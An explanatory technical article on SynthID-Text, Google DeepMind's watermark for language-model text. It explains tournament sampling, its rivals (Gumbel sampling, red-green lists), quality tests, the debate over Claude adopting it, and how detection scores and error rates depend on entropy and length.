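# SynthID-Text: Google DeepMind's watermark for text written by language models

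## What text watermarking is and what the 2024 paper introduced

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, developed SynthID-Text to mark text written by large language models, so that anyone with the secret key can later test a passage for the mark. It slightly steers the model's choice of words, without adding hidden characters, to create a pattern that readers cannot see but a computer with the key can measure. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, by Dathathri, See and colleagues, described the design in Nature in October 2024, when it was already running in Google's chatbot Gemini.

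### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's prompt, and computes the next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

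Developers often adjust the distribution before the software draws a token. The temperature setting makes it flatter or sharper. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so SynthID-Text has no randomness to use for its watermark.

The draw matters more for some words than for others. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives two examples. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and hardly any reader would care which. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica".

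Entropy measures this difference. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. Two equally likely words give one bit, a word at 99% and another at 1% give about 0.08 bits, and a word with probability 1 gives none. Every watermark described below depends on entropy, and the amount available may be shrinking. Dathathri and colleagues note that next-token entropy tends to be lower in larger models, and that training on human ratings of a model's answers can reduce it further.

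### Archives, classifiers and watermarks

The most direct way to check whether a model wrote a text is to save everything the model writes and search the archive. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as a defense against paraphrasing, since a search by meaning can still match a reworded copy. Only the model's owner can run such a search. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut retrieval accuracy by as much as 75%, though it is unclear how much of the original meaning remained.

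Privacy is the more difficult problem. In his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who took leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI, asked how a company could reveal whether its model wrote a given text without revealing how other people used the model. He also pointed out that a company can't use an archive of its model's output to distinguish text that only the model would have produced from text that anyone would have, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

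Classifiers examine the finished text for statistical regularities or stylistic habits, such as AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly", which Anthropic mentions. They need no help from the company that runs the model, so they are the only one of the three methods that can be used on text from a provider that keeps no archive and adds no watermark. But they do poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on, and they may wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often. They also rely on differences between human and machine prose, which may shrink as models improve, so their makers have to keep retraining them. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* reports that some detectors have led to false accusations of cheating against students.

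A watermark is a sign deliberately added to machine-written text so that detectors don't have to rely on accidental ones. Developers can add it by editing finished text, such as by swapping synonyms or inserting unusual Unicode characters, or by training a model to respond in a recognizable way to certain trigger phrases. Both methods can leave noticeable traces, and the second marks only responses to the trigger phrases. SynthID-Text uses a third method, generative watermarking, which changes only how the next token is drawn as the model writes.

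A generative watermark requires the provider's cooperation. It cannot identify text from a company that does not use one, and people who run an open model on their own machines can leave it out. The watermark is also harder to detect in short or predictable passages and after heavy rewriting. Dathathri and colleagues therefore present watermarking as a complement to the other methods.

### The parts of a generative watermark

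Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) observed in *Mark My Words*, a benchmark study of watermarks, that existing schemes were largely combinations of interchangeable parts. Dathathri and colleagues use a similar framework with three components.

- The **seed generator** combines the watermarking key with some of the preceding text and produces a number, the seed. It uses a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input. In the SynthID-Text experiments the input is the key and the last four tokens.
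- The **sampling rule** uses the seed in choosing the next token. Each seed favours a different, apparently arbitrary set of tokens.
- The **scoring function** comes into play later, when someone wants to test a text. It recomputes the seeds from the text and the key, and measures how well the tokens agree with them. A score above a chosen threshold counts as evidence of the watermark.

The scoring function needs neither the prompt nor the model, so testing a text takes little computation. This is why the seed for each word comes from the four tokens before it, which the detector can read in the text.

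The number of tokens to include is a compromise. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson explained that if people are likely to change one word in every K, each score should depend on fewer than K words, but that using a longer stretch of text makes the pattern harder to notice. With a four-token window, replacing one token can spoil the evidence at that position and the next four.

The most basic text watermarks can only be detected as present or absent. *MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) classes SynthID-Text among these "zero-bit" schemes, which cannot carry further information such as the time of writing or the model version.

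### Aaronson's keyed randomness

In 2022, Aaronson publicly proposed a way to watermark text without changing the model's probabilities. Computers already use random numbers to pick each token, so the watermark can replace them with numbers that look random to everyone except the holder of the key.

For each candidate token $i$, the key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest value of $r_i^{1/p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose "grey" has probability 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and their pseudorandom numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. Then "grey" scores $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.31$ and "overcast" scores $0.7^{1/0.4} \approx 0.41$, so the software picks "overcast". Over many different seeds, it picks "grey" 60% of the time.

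The scheme depends on that last fact, which has a short proof. Picking the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$ is the same as picking the smallest $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$. When $r_i$ is uniformly random, $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$ has an exponential distribution with rate $p_i$. Among independent exponential variables, the probability that a particular one is smallest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The probabilities $p_i$ sum to one, so token $i$ wins with probability exactly $p_i$. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule and proves this property. Researchers call such schemes non-distortionary because, averaged over the random numbers, every token keeps its original probability. The name "Gumbel sampling" comes from an equivalent rule, which adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability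 and picks the token with the largest total.

A winning token tends to have an $r$ close to 1, so Aaronson's detector adds up $\ln(1/(1-r))$ over the text. Each term averages 1 in unmarked text and more in marked text. In the AXRP interview, Aaronson said that the length of text needed grows with $\log(1/\alpha)/\delta^2$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of error and $\delta$ is the average entropy per token. Greater confidence therefore takes relatively little extra text, but text with half the entropy has to be about four times as long. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, proposes a more efficient test for the same scheme, but also notes that no distortion-free watermark can work without entropy.

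Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. Given the same key, preceding tokens and probabilities, the rule always selects the same token, so repeated requests produce less varied answers. To make them more varied, Aaronson suggested mixing in some ordinary random draws, though this weakens the mark.

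### The red-green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the model's next-token probabilities. The scheme hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the "hard" version, the model may use only green tokens. If the lists are of equal size, someone who doesn't know them will use a red token about half the time, so a run of even a few dozen tokens with no red ones is very unlikely to occur by chance.

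The hard version fails where entropy is low, meaning that one next token is nearly certain. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", and if "Obama" happens to be red, the model has to write something else. The "soft" version adds a constant $\delta$ (unrelated to Aaronson's) to the score of every green token before the model converts its scores into probabilities. This affects the model's choice much more when several tokens are plausible than when one is nearly certain. With $\delta = 2$, each green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If a green and a red word were equally likely before, the green one now has a probability of 88%. But a red word at 99%, with one green rival at 1%, still keeps about 93%.

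The detector counts green tokens and measures how far the total exceeds the number expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at four standard deviations, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. In a test on 200-token passages from a small open model, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts. Most of those it missed were low-entropy passages, typically ones where the model reproduced memorised text.

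The red-green list is distortionary because it alters the distribution, so its operator has to trade the watermark's strength against the quality of the text. Whether that matters in practice is disputed. Piet and colleagues tested several schemes and found the red-green list the easiest to detect at settings that caused no perceptible loss of quality on ordinary prose. At low temperatures, a median of 60 tokens was enough to detect it. They concluded that a provable guarantee of unchanged output might be unnecessary. But they measured quality by having another language model rate the output on a few hundred tasks, which could easily miss a small loss that would matter to a company with millions of users.

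### What SynthID-Text claimed to add

Dathathri and colleagues kept the sliding-window seed generator that both earlier schemes had used and replaced the sampling rule. Their tournament sampling draws many candidate tokens from the model's distribution and puts them through successive matches decided by keyed scores. An operator can configure it to be non-distortionary, like Aaronson's scheme, or to accept some loss of quality for a stronger watermark. The researchers compared the non-distortionary configuration with Gumbel sampling and the other with the soft red-green list. They used the same seed generator in every case so that any difference in performance would come from the sampling rule.

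Google tested the watermark's effect on quality at an unusually large scale. It sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equivalent number to an unwatermarked one, then compared user ratings over about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. This is good evidence that users do not notice the mark in a single answer. However, the configuration Google tested somewhat reduces variety across answers, though by less than Gumbel sampling does at the same level of detectability.

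The article reports better detection than either rival, with the largest gains over Gumbel sampling when entropy is low. *TextSeal* (2026), which introduces a competing watermark, still treats SynthID-Text as the state of the art among non-deterministic, distortion-free schemes.

The third claim concerns speed. SynthID-Text is the slowest of the three methods, but only slightly. On Gemma 7B-IT, one of Google's open models, it raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%, against 0.26% for Gumbel sampling and 0.28% for the red-green list. The extra work stays the same as models grow, so its share of the total falls. Production systems also commonly use speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens at once and the large one accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues devised ways to combine this with a watermark, which to their knowledge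 nobody had investigated before.

### From announcement to code release

Google DeepMind announced the text watermark on 14 May 2024, before the scientific article appeared. In *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, the company said it was bringing the method to the Gemini app and website, and promised a research paper and open-source code that summer. It also acknowledged that the watermark would be weaker on factual answers and after thorough rewriting or translation.

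OpenAI, where Aaronson had developed his scheme, had still not released a text watermark. In August, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had for almost two years held back a tool for detecting ChatGPT's text, amid intense internal debate.

The Nature article and the code both came out on 23 October, somewhat later than promised. Dathathri and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, the watermark's use in Gemini was the first deployment of a generative text watermark at scale. The AI platform Hugging Face added the method to Transformers, its widely used software library for running language models, and explained in *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) that developers should generate their own keys and keep them private. The release let other companies mark their own models' text, as Anthropic later chose to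 do with Claude, but it did not let the public check whether Gemini had written something, because that requires Google's key.

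## How tournament sampling marks text

Tournament sampling begins after the model has computed the next-token distribution and applied any temperature setting or cutoff, such as a rule that keeps only the 100 most likely tokens. At this point, ordinary software would draw a token at random. In the earlier weather example, suppose that after "The weather today was cold and" the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2, and that each word is a single token.

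### From the key to the g-values

The software first hashes the watermarking key together with the last four tokens, here "today was cold and", to get the seed for this position.

The software then hashes the seed with a candidate token and the number of a layer, which is one round of the tournament. The resulting integer is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. If it falls in the lower half, the token's g-value in that layer is 0; otherwise it is 1. Dathathri and colleagues also tried g-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but mostly used zeros and ones. With their usual 30 layers, "grey" gets a string of 30 zeros and ones that looks random to anyone without the key. The string is different when "grey" follows a different four tokens.

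### The matches

A tournament with three layers needs eight candidates. The software draws them from the model's distribution and allows repeats, so a typical set might hold four copies of "grey", two of "overcast" and two of "windy". It pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher layer-one g-value advances, and the software breaks ties at random. It then pairs the four winners and compares their layer-two g-values, and compares the last two tokens on their layer-three g-values. The software adds the final winner to the text, moves the four-token window along by one, and starts again with a new seed.

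Tokens with more g-values of one tend to win the tournament, so marked text contains more ones than chance would produce, and the detector looks for that excess. The text still makes sense because every candidate is sampled from the model's own distribution. Likely tokens fill many of the places, and tokens with zero probability never enter. When one token is nearly certain, it fills almost all the places and mostly competes against copies of itself. The g-values then hardly affect the outcome, so there is almost no watermark at that position.

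### Thirty layers without a billion candidates

Each added layer doubles the number of candidates. Thirty layers would need $2^{30}$ candidates, or more than a billion, for every token of the answer. The software can avoid this by calculating how likely each token is to win instead of running the matches.

Take a single match in which "grey" and "windy" have a g-value of 1 and "overcast" has 0. "Overcast" can win only if both candidates are "overcast", which has probability $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. "Grey" wins if both candidates are "grey" (0.25), if it meets "overcast" (0.30), and half the time when it meets "windy" (half of 0.20). That adds up to 0.65 and leaves 0.26 for "windy". The same reasoning works for any distribution and gives

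$$p'(x) = p(x)\,(1 + g(x) - r),$$

where $p(x)$ is the token's probability before the match, $p'(x)$ its probability of winning, $g(x)$ its g-value, and $r$ the total probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1. Here $r = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$. Tokens with a 1 have their probability multiplied by 1.3 and those with a 0 by 0.3, which again gives 0.65, 0.09 and 0.26.

The winners of separate matches in layer one are independent draws from this new distribution, so layer two works the same way, with $p'$ in place of $p$. If the layer-two g-values are 1 for "grey" and 0 for the others, $r$ is 0.65 and the probabilities become about 0.88, 0.03 and 0.09. After applying the formula 30 times, the software makes one ordinary random draw from the resulting distribution.

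The example also shows why more layers bring diminishing returns. In *More Haste, Less Speed*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated the chance that a layer's winner has a g-value of 1 as $\frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_x p(x)^2$. This is 65.5% for the original weather probabilities, against 50% in unmarked text. If one word had a probability of 99% and another 1%, it would be only 50.5%. They also proved that each layer, on average, leaves less entropy for the next one to use. To address this, they weaken every layer by blending 80% of its output with 20% of its input distribution. On 150-token passages from a small Llama model, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the share of marked texts detected from 75.1% to 79.7%. So the standard tournament, which makes each layer as strong as a two-way match allows, uses up entropy somewhat too quickly.

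### Why the probabilities average out

The first layer cut "overcast" from 30% to 9%, but the opposite g-values, 0 for "grey" and "windy" and 1 for "overcast", were just as likely. With those values, $r$ is 0.3, and the probabilities of "grey", "overcast" and "windy" become 0.35, 0.51 and 0.14. Averaging the two outcomes gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model's original probabilities.

This works for every set of g-values. Swapping all the zeros and ones changes the multiplier from $1 + g - r$ to $1 - g + r$, and the average of the two is 1. Since the hash makes each pattern exactly as likely as its opposite, every token keeps its original probability on average. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different proof, based on $g$ and $r$ both averaging one half. The g-values in different layers are independent,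 so the result also holds after 30 layers.

Dathathri and colleagues call this weakest form of the non-distortionary property single-token non-distortion. It holds on average over random seeds. But a provider normally uses one key for a long time, and with a fixed key the words "today was cold and" always lead to the same seed and the same g-values. If those g-values make "overcast" less likely, they do so every time the model continues those words.

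### Repeated contexts

This could damage the text within one answer. If a long answer uses the same four-token phrase several times, the watermark would favour the same continuations each time. Earlier research found that such a repeated bias can make a model repeat itself in a loop.

The remedy is repeated context masking. The software keeps a list of the four-token windows it has already used for marking, and when one comes up again, it samples the next token normally, without the key. Dathathri and colleagues show that this extends the guarantee from single tokens to a whole answer, so averaged over keys, any complete text is as likely with the watermark as without it. Masking does leave a few tokens unmarked. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how many in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*. They tested a 5,454-token document for a Gumbel-sampling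 watermark that also used four-token windows, and had to set aside 231 positions, about 4%, because their context had appeared earlier.

In most of the SynthID-Text experiments, the list lasted for only one answer. Two answers to the same prompt therefore start from the same context and the same g-values. If they open with the same word, they also share the next seed, and this continues until their words differ. As a result, watermarked answers to one prompt resemble each other more than unwatermarked answers do, according to the Nature article's supplement, quoted in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026). The supplement adds that this could lower the quality of a system that generates many answers and selects the best.

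Keyvan argues that it also affects ordinary users. Someone who dislikes a suggested sentence and presses "retry" is more likely to get something similar. People who ask a model the same question several times to see whether its answers agree would also get answers that are less independent than they seem. Keyvan cites a small test by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who ran SynthID-Text on an open model and gave it the same prompt five times, asking for an account of a memorable seaside trip. Four of the watermarked results began almost identically, whereas three of the unwatermarked ones had different openings. Five answers are far too few to measure the size of the effect, but its direction agrees with the results in the supplement.

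A provider can reduce the problem by keeping the list for longer. If the list covers the last $K$ answers, the guarantee covers $K$ answers taken together. With an unlimited list, no context would be watermarked twice, but the software would have to store and search a growing history. Fewer and fewer tokens would also be watermarked as common phrases filled the list, so a company with millions of users would probably lose much of the watermark.

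### A stronger mark at some cost in quality

The averaging argument requires exactly two candidates in each match. SynthID-Text's distortionary setting uses three or more. A token with a g-value of 0 can win a match only if every other candidate also has a g-value of 0, which is less likely with more candidates, so each layer leaves a stronger mark.

The distortionary setting makes the model choose its less likely words a little more often, and the effect builds up over the layers. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.9, the only other word has 0.1, and three candidates enter each match. If the two words have equal g-values, the probabilities don't change. If only the likely word has a g-value of 1, it wins unless all three candidates are the other word, so its probability rises to 0.999. If only the other word has a g-value of 1, the likely word wins only if it fills all three places,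 so its probability falls to $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The average over the four equally likely cases is 0.882 instead of 0.9. With two candidates, the average is exactly 0.9. Gemini uses the non-distortionary setting.

### Combining the mark with speculative sampling

Speculative sampling speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose tokens for the large target model to check. The software accepts a proposed token with probability $\min(1, P/Q)$, where $P$ is the target model's probability for it and $Q$ is the draft model's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under the target model than under the draft model.

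Suppose the draft model gives "grey" 0.7, "overcast" 0.2 and "windy" 0.1, while the target model has the usual 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The software always accepts "overcast" and "windy", and accepts "grey" five times in seven, so it accepts 80% of the proposals overall. When it rejects "grey", it chooses "overcast" or "windy" with equal probability, so the final probabilities exactly match the target model's.

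In speculative sampling, the choice to accept or reject a draft token is random and independent of the key, so the final token depends less closely on the key. The detector also cannot determine whether a token came from the draft model's tournament or the target model's, which use different g-values.

In 2024, Dathathri and colleagues proposed two ways of combining watermarking with speculative sampling. One preserves the full strength of the watermark but may slow generation. The other, fast watermarked speculative sampling, keeps the speed but may make the watermark harder to detect. They tested the fast version with Gemma 2B-IT drafting three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B-IT, and the acceptance rate stayed almost the same as without a watermark. The same year, Hu and Huang proved that no method can always both achieve the highest acceptance rate and preserve the watermark exactly.

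That result treats a watermark as either preserved or lost. In *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measure its strength on a continuous scale, by how much knowing the key reduces uncertainty about the next token. The strength of a non-distortionary watermark cannot exceed the entropy of the model's distribution, and it reaches that limit only when the key fully determines the token. Gumbel sampling always reaches the limit. Tournament sampling approaches it as layers are added, but at 30 layers the choice of token is still partly random.

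By this measure SynthID-Text is slightly weaker than Gumbel sampling, even though Dathathri and colleagues found its watermark easier to detect. The two results are compatible because the measure assumes an ideal detector that knows the model's probabilities at every step, and real detectors have to work without them.

The 2026 paper solves this by also using the key to decide whether to accept each proposed token. The decision still looks random and has the same probabilities, so generation doesn't slow down. The detector can now recompute the number behind the decision and use it as a clue to which model's tournament produced the token. The researchers trained a small neural network to make that judgement, whereas the earlier detector took a weighted average of the two scores.

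In tests with a 68-million-parameter Llama model drafting for a 7-billion-parameter one, the number of tokens accepted per step matched that of ordinary speculative sampling. Detection of SynthID-Text at a 1% false positive rate improved, and with 200 tokens it nearly matched that of an ideal detector that always knew which model's g-values to use. This removes most of the conflict between speed and detectability, at least for unedited text. He and colleagues did not test whether the improvement holds after people edit the text.

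### What the quality tests measured

The guarantee for whole answers implies that a single marked answer should be no worse than an unmarked one, on average over keys. Google's live test on Gemini, described earlier, was consistent with this, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked answers.

Dathathri and colleagues calculated the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates as shares of all the feedback of both kinds, so the two rates must add up to 100%. The 0.01% rise in one and the 0.02% fall in the other are therefore the same result, apart from rounding. The result excludes people who disliked an answer but didn't click on either button.

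The smaller side-by-side study was more controlled. Raters compared Gemma 7B-IT's answers to questions from a collection of requests for simple explanations of complicated things. They showed no significant preference, whether or not the researchers counted ties. Automated benchmarks and perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, also showed no significant difference.

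Both human tests could miss some of the watermark's effects. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a bug fix will usually rate whether the answer was useful, and may not notice a slightly flat adjective. Explanatory answers are also a poor test of fiction or poetry, where the choice of a single word can matter a great deal. More seriously, the raters judged answers one at a time or in marked and unmarked pairs, so neither test could show the loss of variety between answers, which is the design's one known drawback. Keyvan looked for a human test of this loss in the Nature article and found none.

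### Does steering word choice make prose worse?

These tests attracted much more attention in August 2026, when Anthropic explained that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The best-known criticism was *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), an essay by the technology writer John Gruber on Daring Fireball. Gruber called the method a form of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent. He thought it unacceptable for a tool to give up "an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to hide clues about a text's origin. In a follow-up, he allowed that the watermark might do no harm but thought this highly unlikely.

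404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* argued that "grey" and "overcast" are not interchangeable, since a writer can have many reasons for preferring one. It pointed to two sample answers from the SynthID-Text study, one with "respiratory failure" and the other with "cessation of breathing". It also quoted the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who accused Anthropic of declaring "words fungible, language random, choice meaningless".

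In the post that provoked this criticism, Anthropic reported no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests, but gave no figures. It also said that the watermark would not push Claude towards a word it would not otherwise have considered, such as "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast". The formula supports the second claim, because a token's probability stays at zero if it starts there, however many times the software multiplies it, and a very unlikely token remains just as unlikely on average.

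The blogger Daniel Jalkut defended the watermark on different grounds in Bitsplitting's *AI Can't Adulterate its Own Writing*. The watermark acts while the model is still choosing its words, so he argued that there is no finished writing for it to spoil.

Officials and experts involved in the EU's rules also rejected the criticism. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Euractiv report in which Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's transparency code, said that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Bontcheva's co-chair, the computer scientist Dino Pedreschi, and a European Commission spokesperson agreed with her.

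Bontcheva's exception for short texts is puzzling if applied to SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting, because the averaging argument doesn't depend on length. Short texts give the detector little evidence, so a provider that wanted to mark them reliably would need a stronger, distortionary watermark, which would affect quality. She may have had this in mind.

On the narrower question of whether a marked answer reads worse, the critics have the weaker case. An unmarked model also chooses at random between "grey" and "overcast", with the same odds on average. The critics' argument would work if the unmarked model picked the best word and the watermark then replaced it. 404 Media's writer came close to conceding the point, recalling that on starting the article they realised the problem was not necessarily the watermark but AI-generated text altogether.

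Anthropic's explanation errs in the opposite direction by treating the watermark as just a new source of randomness. It compares the method to a board game in which players use the digits of pi instead of rolling a die, starting from a random digit. In SynthID-Text, the preceding words determine the starting point, so whenever the same four tokens appear in a new answer, the players start at the same place in pi and read the same digits.

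## How the mark is detected, and what weakens it

To test a text, the detector splits it into tokens and uses the key to recompute each token's g-values, without running the language model. With 30 layers, a 200-token text yields about 6,000 zeros and ones. About half are ones in unmarked text, as with coin flips, and slightly more than half in marked text.

The same five tokens always give the same g-values, so repeating a phrase adds no independent evidence. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts each phrase only once.

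### Three ways to score a text

The simplest score is the mean of all the g-values. In unmarked text these behave like coin flips, so the mean of $n$ of them has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.0065 for 6,000 flips. Only 1% of unmarked texts should score more than 2.33 standard deviations above one half, which puts the threshold for a 1% false positive rate at about 0.515. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) found the same threshold by experiment, using 500 unmarked texts of at most 200 tokens from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model.

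The mean gives all 30 layers equal weight, although the early layers carry most of the evidence and the last ones add mostly noise. Each layer leaves less entropy for the next, so the winner's expected g-value falls. In the earlier weather example, it drops from 0.655 in the first layer to about 0.625 in the second and 0.555 in the third.

The weighted mean corrects for this by counting early layers more. *TextSeal* uses weights that fall steadily from the first layer to the last. The g-values of unmarked text still behave like coin flips, so a detector can convert any weighted score into a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high. This holds for text of any style or subject, which is an advantage over classifiers.

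Some phrases are much more common than others, and a key may happen to give them high g-values. A provider that picks a key at random without testing it could therefore get more false alarms than the formula predicts. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys for each scheme, kept the one whose results on unmarked text were most like coin flips, and confirmed its false positive rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

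The Bayesian score estimates the probability that a text is marked. In the weather example, a first-layer g-value of 1 has a probability of 65.5% in marked text and 50% in unmarked text. Each 1 multiplies the odds that the text is marked by 1.31, and each 0 multiplies them by 0.69. The detector doesn't have access to the model's probabilities, so its developers train it on marked output from the model and on human writing to estimate how much g-values usually change the odds.

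Jiang and colleagues note that the trained Bayesian score has a clearer advantage over the weighted mean when the g-values are zeros and ones, as they usually are in SynthID-Text. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, a 2024 study from ETH Zurich, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev point out that the trained detector recognises the watermark and, in part, the model's own style. This makes it harder to fool with forged text that another model wrote.

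*TextSeal* raised the main objection to the Bayesian score in 2026: it has no guaranteed false positive rate. No threshold can ensure, for example, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. TextSeal's developers, who work at Meta and have a rival watermark to promote, also found that the score became much less reliable on kinds of text outside its training data, and they could not reproduce the original results. But the point about guarantees doesn't depend on their experiments, and Jovanović and colleagues also say that the Bayesian score loosens the statistical guarantee. A provider can still measure the false positive rate on a large collection of unmarked texts, but the result may not hold for kinds of writing that the collection lacks. The weighted mean seems the better choice for accusing a person of using AI, even if it misses more marked texts.

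### Why entropy and length matter

The strength of the evidence in one layer depends on $C = \sum_i p_i^2$, the probability that the two candidates in a match are the same token. If they are, the winner's g-value is a coin flip. If they differ, the winner has a 0 only when both do, so its average is three quarters. The earlier formula for the winner's g-value can therefore be written as

$$E[g] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - C}{4}.$$

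The weather probabilities gave an expected g-value of 0.655. If one token has a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, $C$ is about 0.96 and the expected g-value is only 0.51.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and the detector uses one layer. If every choice is as open as in the weather example, the average g-value should be about 4.4 standard deviations above chance, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts would catch about 98% of marked texts. If every choice is 98% certain, the average should be only 0.3 standard deviations above chance, and the same detector would catch about 2%.

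The mark is easier to detect in longer texts, but the improvement is slow because the number of standard deviations above chance grows with the square root of the number of tokens. With 50 weather-like tokens instead of 200, the average is only 2.2 standard deviations above chance, and the detector would miss more than half of the marked texts. The nearly certain text would need about 50,000 tokens to give as much evidence as 200 weather-like ones. These numbers only illustrate the pattern, because real prose mixes open and nearly certain choices, and more layers add evidence. But the underlying theory predicts real error rates well. Jiang and colleagues used $C$ to estimate the error rate of a tournament watermark that carries one bit of information. For 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B, they predicted 0.28% and measured 0.20%.

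Short factual answers, such as the name of a capital city, can therefore hold very little of the watermark. The same is true of code to some extent, because much of its syntax is fixed. Fernandez and colleagues used watermarked models to rewrite existing text and found that most schemes did well on books but poorly on code, because the rewritten program still had to work. Few factual answers are long enough for the evidence of a watermark to add up, but any real choice of words leaves some, so *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, slightly overstates the problem when it calls low-entropy text "fundamentally unwatermarkable".

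Proofreading is another low-entropy task. When a student asks a model to correct the spelling in an essay, the model mostly copies the student's words, so nearly every token is close to certain and the result should contain very little watermark. If the model rephrases whole sentences, it has more choice of words and the text contains more of the watermark.

A detector can find more of the mark in mixed text by giving more weight to positions where the model had several plausible words to choose from. *TextSeal* estimates which positions these are by running a small language model over the text, which slows detection. It reports large gains, whereas Fernandez and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *TextSeal*, had found only modest gains when rewriting existing text.

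### How well detection works on unedited text

According to Nature Asia, Dathathri and colleagues measured SynthID-Text's lead over earlier methods on several publicly available models. Later independent tests have also shown that SynthID-Text works well on open-ended prose, but they have not reproduced its lead over Gumbel sampling.

In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) had three open models (OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1-8B) continue 1,000 passages from the web. They set the false positive rate at 1% and used the best standard score for each watermark. For SynthID-Text, they used g-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the share of marked texts the detector missed, averaged over the three models.

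| Temperature | Length in tokens | SynthID-Text missed | Gumbel sampling missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 200 | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 58.8% | 18.5% |
| 0.3 | 400 | 44.4% | 15.1% |

The change in temperature affects detection far more than the change in length, because a lower temperature leaves less entropy. This is a practical concern, since developers often use low temperatures for customer service, factual answers and code.

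He, Shang and colleagues also tried tests that compare the whole distribution of scores with the one expected by chance, instead of adding the scores up. At a temperature of 0.3 and 400 tokens, a chi-squared test cut the miss rate for SynthID-Text from 44.4% to 10.4%. Much of this gain came from repetition, because models repeat themselves more at low temperatures, and repeated phrases give repeated scores that distort the distribution. The false positive rate stayed close to 1% on ordinary human text, but song lyrics or legal boilerplate, which also repeat phrases, might produce more false positives. Detectors that count each phrase only once would lose most of the gain.

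Nemecek and colleagues used the mean score to check 500 marked texts from Gemma-2-9b-it, each at most 200 tokens long. They detected 86.6% of the texts at a false positive rate of about 1%.

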